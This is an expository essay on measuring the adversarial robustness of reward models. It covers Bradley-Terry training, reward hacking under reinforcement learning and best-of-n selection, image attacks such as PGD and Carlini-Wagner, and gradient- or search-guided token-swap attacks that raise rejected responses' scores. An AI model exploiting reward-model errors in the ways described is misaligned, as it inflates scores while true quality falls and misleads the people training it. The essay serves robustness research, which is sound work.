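# Measuring the robustness of reward models when text rules out image-style adversarial attacks

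## Reward models, and how robustness is measured for images and speech

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score meant to track human preference. Companies that train large language models rely on these scores because people cannot grade every response a model produces during training. Training changes the language model so that its responses score higher.

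A reward model works only as long as its scores stay accurate on responses that no grader has seen. For image and speech models, the standard measure of robustness is the size of the smallest input change that causes an error. Reward models have no agreed equivalent. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) attributes this difference to two features: language is discrete, and a reward model errs on pairs of responses, so altering a single response does not by itself count as an error. How far these features rule out an image-style measure depends on how a reward model produces its scores, what puts pressure on those scores, and what exactly the image measure captures.

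### Where the score comes from

Most reward models are converted language models. Text enters a language model as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For each token the model looks up an embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model, and everything after that is arithmetic on vectors. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. Developers who want a reward model remove that layer and attach one with a single output. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the simplest form as

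r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, φ(x, y) is the vector in which the network sums up the two together (4,096 numbers long in the open model LLaMA 7B), and η is a list of weights, one for each entry of that vector. In practice developers usually adjust the whole network during training along with η.

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt, one that an annotator picked as better (the chosen response) and one that they didn't (the rejected response). Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political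 positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

A rule from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to choices. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. Then

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and training minimises the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 3 and the Zuma answer at 2. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model in effect predicts that 73% of annotators would prefer Ramaphosa. The loss on this pair is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31, and training would adjust the weights to correct the order of the scores. At a gap of 3, the probability is already 95% and the loss is about 0.05, so the pair changes the weights less than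 pairs with a higher loss do.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 103 and 102 would fit the data exactly as well as 3 and 2. Liu and colleagues point out that pairwise data can therefore identify only differences between scores. You can't tell from a score of 7 alone whether a response is good. For this reason, reward models are usually evaluated by their preference accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. An error here is a pair that the model puts in the wrong order.

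The loss also constrains scores only where there are comparison pairs. If no annotator compared a sensible answer with forty lines of repeated punctuation, the training objective doesn't determine the punctuation's score, which is whatever the fitted function happens to produce.

### Two ways to optimise against the score

Developers put the finished reward model to work as a target, and there are two common ways of doing it.

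One is reinforcement learning. The language model under training, which the field calls the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Pure maximisation of the score goes wrong quickly, so developers add a penalty on the distance between the policy π and its starting point π₀. The objective becomes

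maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL divergence is a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting one, and τ sets the price of moving. This objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give in their derivation of a related training method:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

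The optimal policy depends exponentially on reward, so an error in the reward model can greatly change a response's probability. Suppose the reward model overrates a bad response by 3 points. At τ = 1, the optimal policy makes that response e³ ≈ 20 times more likely, relative to all the others, than a correct score would have made it. At τ = 0.5, the factor is about 400. The penalty still restrains the policy, because a response with negligible probability under π₀ needs an enormous multiplier before it matters. But the penalty is the same whether the reward is accurate or mistaken.

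The other use is best-of-n selection, which does not change the language model's weights. The system draws n responses to the same prompt, scores each of them and returns the one with the highest score. This is a very simple optimiser, but it has the same problem. Suppose one in a thousand of a policy's responses is an oddity that the reward model wrongly scores above any sensible response. With the same policy and reward model, such an oddity appears and wins on about 1.6% of prompts when n = 16, and on about 63% when n = 1,000.

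A policy can act as an adversary to a reward model even though, unlike a security attack, it is not designed to exploit errors. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection favour responses with high scores. Since a score is true quality plus some error, they favour responses with large errors that raise the score as well as responses of high quality. The result is reward hacking, in which the reward model's score rises while true quality stays flat or falls. The literature also calls this overoptimisation when it comes from optimising too far, and has measured how it grows with the amount of optimisation. The errors can be crude. Bukharin and colleagues found that well-regarded reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle.

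### Three things that "robust" can mean

Invariance means that a reward model's score stays the same when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. For example, "Cyril Ramaphosa is the president" and "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa" should get about the same score.

Sensitivity means that scores fall when quality falls. For example, replacing Ramaphosa's name with Zuma's in a correct answer should lower the score a lot, even though every other word stays the same.

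A reward model is resistant to optimisation if searching for high-scoring outputs cannot inflate their scores, so the output that scores highest after a long search is good.

A reward model can have one of these properties and lack another. A model that returns 5 for every input is perfectly invariant, and no search can inflate its scores, but it is useless because it has no sensitivity. A more realistic model might score paraphrases and factual errors in ordinary prose correctly and still give its highest score to a junk string that no paraphrase test would contain. Researchers can test invariance with edits that preserve meaning by construction, but to test resistance they need a separate judgement of the winning response. Since nobody can observe true quality directly, they use a stand-in called the gold reward, which can be human judges, a judge model, a stronger reward model, or a program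 that checks answers.

The image measure is mostly a test of invariance, because it tests whether a label stays the same when the picture looks the same to a person. But it uses optimisation to search for the worst change of a given size, whereas a plain invariance test would try some typical changes.

### Norm balls and gradient attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has constructed to make a model err. To turn the existence of such inputs into a measurement, researchers first fix a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, what it can see and how much it may search. For images the standard choice starts from the fact that a picture is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three per pixel in colour), each between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a list of changes δ to the image x, and a norm says how large δ is. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards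 Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

- L₀ counts the pixels that differ at all.
- L₂ is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values change.

All the images within distance ε of the original make up a norm ball, and the attacker may pick any of them. With L∞ and ε = 8/255, a common setting, the attacker can change a pixel with brightness 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 to any value from 92 to 108. Most evaluations are also white-box, so the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, whereas a black-box attacker sees only the outputs.

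Gradients matter because they show, for every pixel at once, which direction of change raises the model's loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the quickest possible attack on this, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss on the image x with its correct label y. Every pixel moves by the full permitted amount, up or down, whichever increases the loss more. The reasoning behind this began with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum w · x. Adding δ shifts that sum by w · δ, and under an L∞ limit of ε the shift is largest when every entry of δ has size ε and the same sign as its weight. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, the output moves by εmn, so the effect grows with the size of the image even though ε stays fixed. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203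 inputs. With weights of average size 0.01, changing each input by 1/255, which a human viewer wouldn't notice, moves the sum by about 10.5.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect by comparison, because its effects on the model's output cancel on average. A model can therefore tolerate noise and still be highly vulnerable to attack. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the one-step attack with ε = 0.25 gave one of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested an error rate of 89.4%. Training the network on noisy digits left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training it on images produced by the attack reduced the error to 17.9%.

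Their explanation for why deep networks are vulnerable, that the networks behave too much like linear models, has not held up as well as the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are unusually non-linear in the directions where adversarial examples lie. The attack still works, but a single straight step is a rough way to search a non-linear function.

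Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

PGD starts at a random point of the ball, moves every pixel by a small α in the harmful direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Whenever a step leaves the ball, the projection Π moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. For L∞, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The evaluator then restarts from other random points and keeps the worst result. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

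Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave a reason to trust PGD. They described robustness as two nested problems. The inner problem is the attack, which finds the δ in the ball that maximises the loss. The outer problem is the defence, which finds the network weights that minimise this worst-case loss. The loss has many local maxima, so a PGD run could stop at one far below the highest. The team ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The maxima it found were far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but their loss values were almost the same, with no outliers. More runs are therefore unlikely to find a much higher loss. The team called this a conjecture about attacks that use gradients, and said that isolated higher maxima could still exist.

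Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly at every point of the ball. In practice, evaluators report the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Robust accuracy has improved since then, but rather slowly. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 with 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on clean images, while the best ordinary classifiers get about 99.5% of clean images right. The 46% and the 75% come from different suites of attacks, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of progress.

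### The smallest distortion

Robust accuracy fixes the size of the ball and counts failures. The alternative is to fix the failure and look for the smallest change that produces it, the minimal distortion. For a linear classifier this takes only school geometry. Let

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

and let the classifier answer "yes" when f is positive and "no" when it is negative. At the point (1, 1) the score is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so the answer is "yes". The weights (3, 4) form a vector of length 5, which means the score falls by 5 for every unit travelled straight towards the boundary. The nearest error therefore lies 2/5 = 0.4 away. To get there, move by −0.24 in x₁ and −0.32 in x₂. At the new point, (0.76, 0.68), the score is exactly 0, and any step beyond it flips the answer.

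The distance in this example depends on the norm. It is 0.4 under L₂, but only 2/7 ≈ 0.29 under L∞, which counts only the largest change to any coordinate. The distance also determines whether the point counts as robust at a given radius, so the point is robust in an L₂ ball of radius 0.3 and a failure in one of radius 0.5. The scale of the score doesn't affect the distance. Multiplying f by ten raises the score at (1, 1) to 20, which looks far more confident, but the boundary doesn't move and the nearest error is still 0.4 away under L₂. An evaluator can therefore infer little about robustness from a raw score margin without knowing how much an attacker can reduce it per unit of distance.

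A deep network has no such formula. *DeepFool* (2015) replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the network's label changes. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats the size of the resulting change to the input as a measure of robustness.

Carlini and Wagner searched harder. They wanted a specific wrong label t and posed the task as

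minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t, with x + δ a valid image

where C(x) is the label that the classifier assigns. Gradient methods cope badly with the condition on the label, which is either met or not, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ). The function g compares the network's raw output for t with its highest raw output for any other label. It is positive while t trails and stops at zero once t is in front, so the optimiser gets no credit for making the wrong answer more confident than it has to be. The constant c weighs success against size. Too small, and the attack fails; too large, and it barges across the boundary with more distortion than it needed. They tuned c by binary search, looking for the smallest value that still worked.

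The attack succeeded on every image tested. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the average L₂ distortion needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong label was 0.96. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an image, this would be about half of one brightness step per value. Under L∞, the attack could make the classifier give a photograph any chosen label by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

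Speech followed the same recipe. In Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, the input is a waveform, 16,000 numbers for each second of sound, and the attacker adds a quiet signal so that a speech-to-text system transcribes a phrase of the attacker's choosing. Size here is loudness relative to the original recording, in decibels:

dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

A more negative number means a quieter change. They attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, using 100 recordings with ten wrong target transcriptions each, and counted an attack as successful only if the output matched the target letter for letter. Every attack succeeded. The mean was −31 dB, at which the peak of the added signal is about 3% as high as the peak of the recording. Each attack needed gradients through the whole system, including the step that converts sound into frequencies, and took about an hour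 on a consumer graphics card.

### What the number depends on

A minimal distortion of 0.4, or of −31 dB, is informative because images and sound have some convenient properties.

Gradient-based attacks need an input that is continuous, or nearly so, because a small step in the gradient's direction must also be a valid input. Digital images don't strictly meet this requirement, since brightness comes in 256 levels, but the levels are close enough together that solutions to the continuous problem can be converted into working attacks. Carlini and Wagner solved the continuous problem first and then rounded every pixel to the nearest level. Where rounding spoiled an attack, they tried changing single pixels to neighbouring levels, and this repair never failed.

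There also has to be a distance within which changes keep the true label. Otherwise the "error" might be a correct response to an input that has really changed. Goodfellow and colleagues justified very small values of ε by noting that an 8-bit image file discards all detail below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. For larger values of ε, the justification is human perception. They allowed ε = 0.25 on MNIST because each pixel there amounts to ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. The norms only approximate what people perceive. Carlini and Wagner say that none of them is perfect, and their own L₀ attacks, which change a few pixels by a lot, were visible. For audio, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that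 people could easily identify the changes in the targeted speech attacks of the time. They replaced plain loudness as the measure of distortion with a model of auditory masking, the effect by which one sound hides another. A listening study confirmed that the new changes were effectively imperceptible, and the attack still reached its target every time.

The gradients must also lead close to the worst case. The 100,000 restarts by Mądry and colleagues are the evidence that they usually do for images. If they didn't, a distortion figure would reflect the attack at least as much as the model.

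A robustness figure measured with attacks always depends partly on the attack. A successful attack proves that an error exists at a certain distance from the input, but a closer one may exist. The figure is therefore an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. On the same CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool needed an average L₂ distortion of 0.85, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 0.17, so the choice of attack alone could make the network look five times as robust.

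Defensive distillation is the best-known example of a defense that later attacks broke. This training method had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then reached 100% against it, with distortions only slightly larger than on undefended networks. They found that the method made the network's raw outputs roughly a hundred times larger, so the probabilities computed from them were almost exactly 0 or 1, and the gradients became so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero. Several of the older attacks had failed because they had no gradient to follow, even though the adversarial examples still existed.

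Better-designed attacks have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) tested an adversarially trained MNIST classifier and found a difference of over 22% between its robust accuracy under PGD and the lower figure under the paper's own attack. The usual remedy is to run several different kinds of attack and use the worst result. AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced, combines two variants of PGD with two attacks of other kinds. It counts an input as robust only if all four attacks fail, because some classifiers resist one attack almost completely but are vulnerable to another. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats a 2019 checklist by Carlini and others,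 which recommends adapting the attack to the defence, using a diverse set of attacks, and verifying that each has converged. These steps still give only an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a formal certificate, a proof that no error exists within the ball, which is much harder to obtain.

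## Why the image measure does not carry over to text and preference pairs

Bukharin and colleagues give two reasons why the image measure does not carry over. The first is that language is discrete, which they say makes attacks on language models "challenging" and robustness harder to define. The second is that reward model errors occur on preference pairs, so an attacker has to produce an adversarial pair rather than a single input. They conclude that the only known reliable way to quantify a reward model's robustness is to train a policy against it and see how long reward hacking takes to appear. They add that even this is difficult, because human evaluation is costly and small misalignments are easy to miss.

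This argument conflates several problems that differ in force. Because text is discrete, it is harder to search for an attack. Without a distance within which edits are known to be harmless, an attack is harder to interpret once found. Preference pairs change what counts as an error. A further problem, which the argument omits at that point, is that a policy under training has no original text to stay close to.

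### A gradient step leaves the vocabulary

A made-up model has two-dimensional embeddings and three tokens: "good" at (1.0, 0.2), "lamp" at (1.8, 0.8) and "bad" at (0.4, 1.0). If the loss rises fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8), a step of length 0.1 in that direction moves "good" to (1.06, 0.28), which is not the embedding of any token. To get actual text, an attacker has to return to a real token. The nearest is "good", 0.1 away, while "lamp" is 0.90 away and "bad" is 0.98 away. If the attacker returns to the nearest token after every step, the word never changes. Carlini and Wagner could round their images because neighbouring brightness levels are only 1/255 apart, but token embeddings do not form such a fine grid.

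There are ways around this. The attacker can let the steps add up and round only at the end. After six steps in the same direction the point is (1.36, 0.68), which is closer to "lamp" (0.46) than to "good" (0.60). Or the attacker can skip the walk and use the gradient to rank the possible swaps. To a first approximation, replacing one token with another changes the loss by

change ≈ ∇L · (e_new − e_old)

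where e_old and e_new are the two embeddings. If the gradient has length 1, this gives 0.96 for "lamp" and 0.28 for "bad", so the attacker tries "lamp" first. The estimate extrapolates in a straight line over a distance of 1.0, ten times the original step, so it can be badly off, and the attacker has to run the model on the new text to check. It is still a gradient attack on text. HotFlip and GCG, two well-known attacks on language models, choose token swaps in roughly this way.

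For the point about discreteness, Bukharin and colleagues cite a benchmark paper. There, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, write that most gradient-based attacks on image and audio models no longer apply to language, because words are discrete. Yet two of the attacks in their own benchmark optimise with full access to the model's weights. One of them, CompAttack, minimises

‖e*‖ + c · g(x′)

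where e* is a change to the embeddings and g is the attack's objective on the altered text x′. This is Carlini and Wagner's objective moved into embedding space, with an extra constraint that keeps the result near permitted typos and word substitutions. The other, T3, perturbs a vector that stands for a whole sentence and has a decoder write the sentence out again, so the output is always made of real words. Before any quality filter, T3 had the highest success rate of the eight attacks in their comparison on four of the five tasks, at 91% to 98%.

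Gradients also help attackers fool reward models. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used gradient-guided swaps to raise the scores of rejected responses above those of chosen ones. The attack succeeded in 95.3% of attempts against a 3-billion-parameter reward model that had no adversarial training.

Applied unchanged to text, the image measure would report how far token embeddings have to move before a reward model makes an error. That distance would describe inputs that never occur, because no policy can output a point between two tokens. Researchers already run PGD on token embeddings as a training method, and some evidence from that training suggests the distance would also be a poor guide to real text. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models with PGD at increasing strengths and checked whether attacks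 on the text then needed more edits. The rank correlation between training strength and edits needed, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.35 for gradient-guided swaps and 0.17 for swaps that a language model proposed. When they trained on gradient-guided swaps of real tokens instead, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.72. This evidence is indirect because they did not measure the embedding distance itself.

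### No distance guarantees the same meaning

With images, a small enough ε makes it safe to assume that the correct label hasn't changed. That assumption isn't safe for text. Deleting "not" and a space from "Do not take it with alcohol" removes only four characters but reverses the advice, while "Avoid drinking while you're on this medicine" gives the same advice as the original with almost none of the same words. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) write in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that an indistinguishable change "lacks a clear analog in text", because a reader can always tell two different texts apart.

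Their paper compares the available substitutes. The simplest is edit distance, which counts changed characters. They illustrate its weakness with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Turning "summer's" into "winter's" takes four character edits and changes the meaning. A version with "5umm3r's" and a garbled "compare" takes nine, but a reader can still recover the line. A limit of five edits would therefore allow the change in meaning while excluding the misspelled version that readers can still understand.

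Embedding similarity is meant to track meaning more closely. A separate model, the encoder, turns each word or sentence into a vector, and the attacker accepts an edit if the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors is above a threshold. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way. Thresholds have varied a lot. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near neighbours until a classifier's output changes, accepted word pairs with a cosine as low as 0.5, while the similar GeneticAttack required 0.75. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, but a person might also read the edited review as negative.

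The third option is to ask people. Morris and colleagues had judges rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that an edit had preserved the meaning, and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. The wording of the question matters because people may well call two texts "similar" when a single decisive word differs, and earlier studies often asked only about similarity.

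They then raised TextFooler's thresholds until judges did agree, which required a cosine similarity of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, the attack success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Removing only the word threshold raised it back to 53–87%. The classifiers under attack were the same throughout, so the same model looks fragile or fairly robust depending on how the evaluator sets the similarity filter.

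The choice of threshold can also distort comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but that lead came from accepting worse edits. When Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both search methods, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose constraints and by 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones.

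### What the 90% figure in AdvGLUE counts

The best-known estimate of how often text attacks go wrong comes from AdvGLUE, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built by applying 14 attack methods to five language-understanding tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review. They report that around 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators. Their own breakdown supports a weaker statement. The filter had four stages, and people took part only in the last two. Averaged over the five tasks, for the word-level attacks, the stages removed these shares of all examples:

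| Reason for removal | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Did not also fool the other test models | 54.6% |
| Changed more than 15% of the words | 25.9% |
| Fewer than four of five annotators agreed on a label | 7.7% |
| Annotators agreed on a label other than the original | 4.6% |
| Kept | 7.2% |

An example that fools one model and not the others is a valid attack on the first model. Human annotators rejected about 63% of the examples they saw, but only about 12% of the total, because most examples never reached them.

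That figure is a better estimate of invalidity, but it is still flawed. An edit that changes the meaning should change the answer of every competent model, so the first stage probably let invalid edits through more readily than valid ones. Individual annotators also made mistakes, matching the official label on only 80% to 89% of unedited examples. If their mistakes were independent, between 9% and 25% of unedited examples would have failed to get at least four correct votes out of five. The rejection rate also depended on the type of edit. On film reviews, annotators rejected about 22% of the typo-based edits that reached them and 63% of TextFooler's. Some odd edits passed every stage, including one that changed "influenced" to "infected" in a question about which people you've never met have influenced your life the most.

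Other studies also find that synonym substitution can change a text's meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that four widely used substitution methods produce a large fraction of ungrammatical or meaning-changing replacements, partly because methods that use the WordNet dictionary ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a milder result. After a synonym swap, annotators gave the same sentiment for 85% of original examples and 71% of the examples its attack constructed. But judging only sentiment is a lenient test, because a swap can change much of a review's content without changing its sentiment.

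The problem is worse for reward models. For most classification tasks, an edit that keeps the meaning also keeps the label. Morris and colleagues give the exception of a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label. Such exceptions are common with reward models, because wording, tone and grammar affect which responses people prefer. Half of TextFooler's edits introduced grammatical errors, and a lower score for a response with such errors may be correct.

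### An error needs a second response and a verdict

An image classifier can be wrong about a single picture, but a reward model's scores have no natural zero, so a rise from 2 to 2.8 after an edit is not an error in itself. Preference accuracy doesn't set a unit for the scores either, because it would stay the same if every score were multiplied by ten. Bukharin and colleagues rescale each reward model's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before comparing them across models.

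The image measure can be adapted to a single fixed pair, because the difference r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) behaves like the output of an ordinary classifier. It is positive when the model ranks the pair correctly and negative when it doesn't, so an evaluator can look for the smallest edit that makes it negative. But the size of that edit is a property of the pair, not of either response alone. Suppose a rejected response scores 2 and each edit adds 0.4. It needs two edits to overtake a chosen response that scores 2.5, three to overtake one that scores 3, and eight to overtake one that scores 5. The evaluator can therefore quadruple the measured distance by pairing the same rejected response with a different chosen one.

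The harder part is deciding whether an attack succeeded. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful when the target reward model scores one response higher and the gold reward scores the other higher. TextFooler produces only one new response, so they paired each edited response with the original. Because the two are nearly the same, their gold rewards are close to a tie, and chance alone can produce a disagreement. In a test where the gold reward was another reward model, TextFooler succeeded on 18.8% of held-out prompts by this criterion. When they required the edited response to score above average with the target reward model and almost two standard deviations below average with the gold reward, TextFooler's success rate fell to zero.

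The choice of judge has an even larger effect. Against three large reward models, TextFooler had these success rates according to human annotators and two language models acting as judges:

| Reward model | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 19.6% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13.2% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 17.9% | 38% | 2% |

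For the Skywork model, the success rate is 28 times as high with one judge as with another. The judges roughly agree on which reward model is the most vulnerable, but the human ordering could easily be noise because the human figures come from 50 samples per method and have standard errors of about 5 points.

A smaller perturbation to an image makes its original label more likely to still be correct. But when an edited response is compared with the original, a smaller edit makes the verdict less reliable, because the two responses are closer to a tie.

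### A policy does not start from a text

So far the attacker has had an original text to edit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues questioned that assumption even for images in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They sorted attackers by what they may submit. The most restricted attacker receives an example and may change it only in ways that a person can't detect. Less restricted attackers must preserve some content or avoid looking suspicious, and the least restricted may submit anything. They argued that research on defences had concentrated on small changes without showing that real attackers face that limit. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture heavily to evade automatic detection, because the viewers are on the attacker's side and only want to see the fight.

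A policy under training is close to the unrestricted end, because it writes each response from scratch instead of slightly altering a good one. It is usually restrained by a KL penalty, which has little to do with edit distance. Suppose the starting policy gives each of two completely different answers with probability 1%, and the first answer with one strange typo with probability 0.0001%. In the formula for the optimal policy with τ = 1, the version with the typo needs a reward 9.2 points higher than the second answer to become equally likely. The KL penalty therefore holds back the typo version far more than the second answer, even though the typo version is closer to the first answer by edit distance.

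Robustness to small edits may therefore be the wrong quantity, even where it can be measured. Among other failures, Bukharin and colleagues found high scores for responses that simply repeat the prompt, which a search through small edits to a good answer would not have found. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a metric stops being useful once people optimise for it. That description fits reward models better than image classifiers, because developers build a reward model as a metric to optimise.

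Resistance to small edits could still matter, because a policy might learn small tricks along with large ones, and a reward model with few local errors may have fewer errors elsewhere. Tamber and colleagues found that training reward models on edited and corrupted text led to policies that a judge model preferred. However, their training mixed several methods, including inserting whole sentences, so the result can't show that resistance to small edits was the cause.

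This mismatch is a better reason than the discreteness of text for Bukharin and colleagues' conclusion that one should watch for reward hacking during training. Even if text were continuous, a policy could still write something far from any reference response.

### How much of the argument stands

Gradient attacks on text are possible, and Bukharin and colleagues call them only "challenging." Their experiments don't test such attacks because, for simplicity, they compared their own method only with text attacks that don't use gradients. They attribute the low success rates of those attacks to their being designed for weaker models such as BERT and not for preference pairs. The amount of search is another plausible explanation. They gave TextFooler at most 100 candidates per response, whereas Tamber and colleagues tried 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 in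 all. The two teams also attacked different reward models and used different success criteria, so the gap in their results has several possible causes.

The weaker claim still holds, namely that no attack on text yields a distance that researchers agree on and that keeps the correct answer fixed. Neither edit distance nor embedding similarity meets both conditions, and people checking a reward model have to judge which response is better, not just whether the meaning is the same.

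Tamber and colleagues propose a measure that does not need a distance. They argue that it is hard to tell when open-ended generation has failed, but that models that score text have "crisp, testable failure conditions", such as a rejected response outscoring the chosen one after an attack. They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, each with one chosen and three rejected responses. They kept only the prompts on which every tested model ranked the chosen response first, then edited the rejected responses and counted how many outscored the chosen one. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and counted any rise in its score as a failure.

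Counting any score increase as a reward model error works well for plain corruption, because deleting random characters or inserting an unrelated sentence almost never improves an answer. The evaluator only has to assume that the edit didn't make the response better, which is a much weaker assumption than that the edit preserved its meaning.

The success criterion works less well when the edited text is still readable. The "rejected" label comes from a comparison made before the edits, and the criterion doesn't require anyone to compare the answers again. If the rejected answer names Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president, changing the name can make it correct. A reward model that then prefers it would be right, but the test would record a successful attack. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that when a single swap proposed by a language model raises a response's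 score, the swap may be valid in context and the small rise unimportant.

The criterion also shows only whether an attack succeeded within a given search, not how robust the model is. With the search budget that Tamber and colleagues used, swaps proposed by a language model succeeded at least 96% of the time against every reward model in their main comparison, including the adversarially trained ones, so the success rate barely distinguishes the models. They therefore also report the average number of search steps. Against the undefended reward model, the average was 49 for swaps proposed by a language model and 94 for gradient-guided swaps. Step counts can rank two reward models under the same attack, but they depend on the search used, whereas an L∞ distance of 8/255 describes the altered picture no matter how the attacker found it.

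## Token-swap attacks guided by gradients or by search

Step counts like those of Tamber and colleagues come from attacks that start with an existing response and change it piece by piece until its score is high enough. The count depends heavily on how the attacker picks each change. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 200-token response allows about 25.6 million single-token swaps, and an attacker who scored them all would have to run the reward model that many times to make one edit. Every practical attack therefore needs a way to decide, with little compute, which swaps to score.

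### Estimating a swap from the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient for this. One forward run of the model and one backward pass give the gradient at every position in the text, so the attacker can apply the linear estimate, the change in embedding times the gradient, to all the swaps at once. (HotFlip itself raises a classifier's loss. Against a reward model, the attacker puts the score in its place.)

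Suppose the old token's embedding is (1.0, 0.2), the candidate's is (0.4, 1.1), and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8). The difference between the embeddings is (−0.6, 0.9), so the predicted gain is −0.36 + 0.72 = 0.36. Running the reward model on the edited text tests this estimate. If the score rises from 2.00 to 2.31, the estimate was about right. If it falls to 1.85 instead, the score function is not linear between the two embeddings, and the swap is useless.

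Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly attacked a news classifier that read text character by character. In a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday, changing the last letter of "mood" to a "P" moved the classifier from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. To find effective combinations of changes, they used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partly edited texts at each step and extends each of them. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. The edits had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy went from 87.5% to 85.7%.

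The same method did far worse on whole words. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes what a film review means, so the team allowed only swaps between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and excluded very common words. Under those rules, they found one- or two-word swaps that fooled the classifier for only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.
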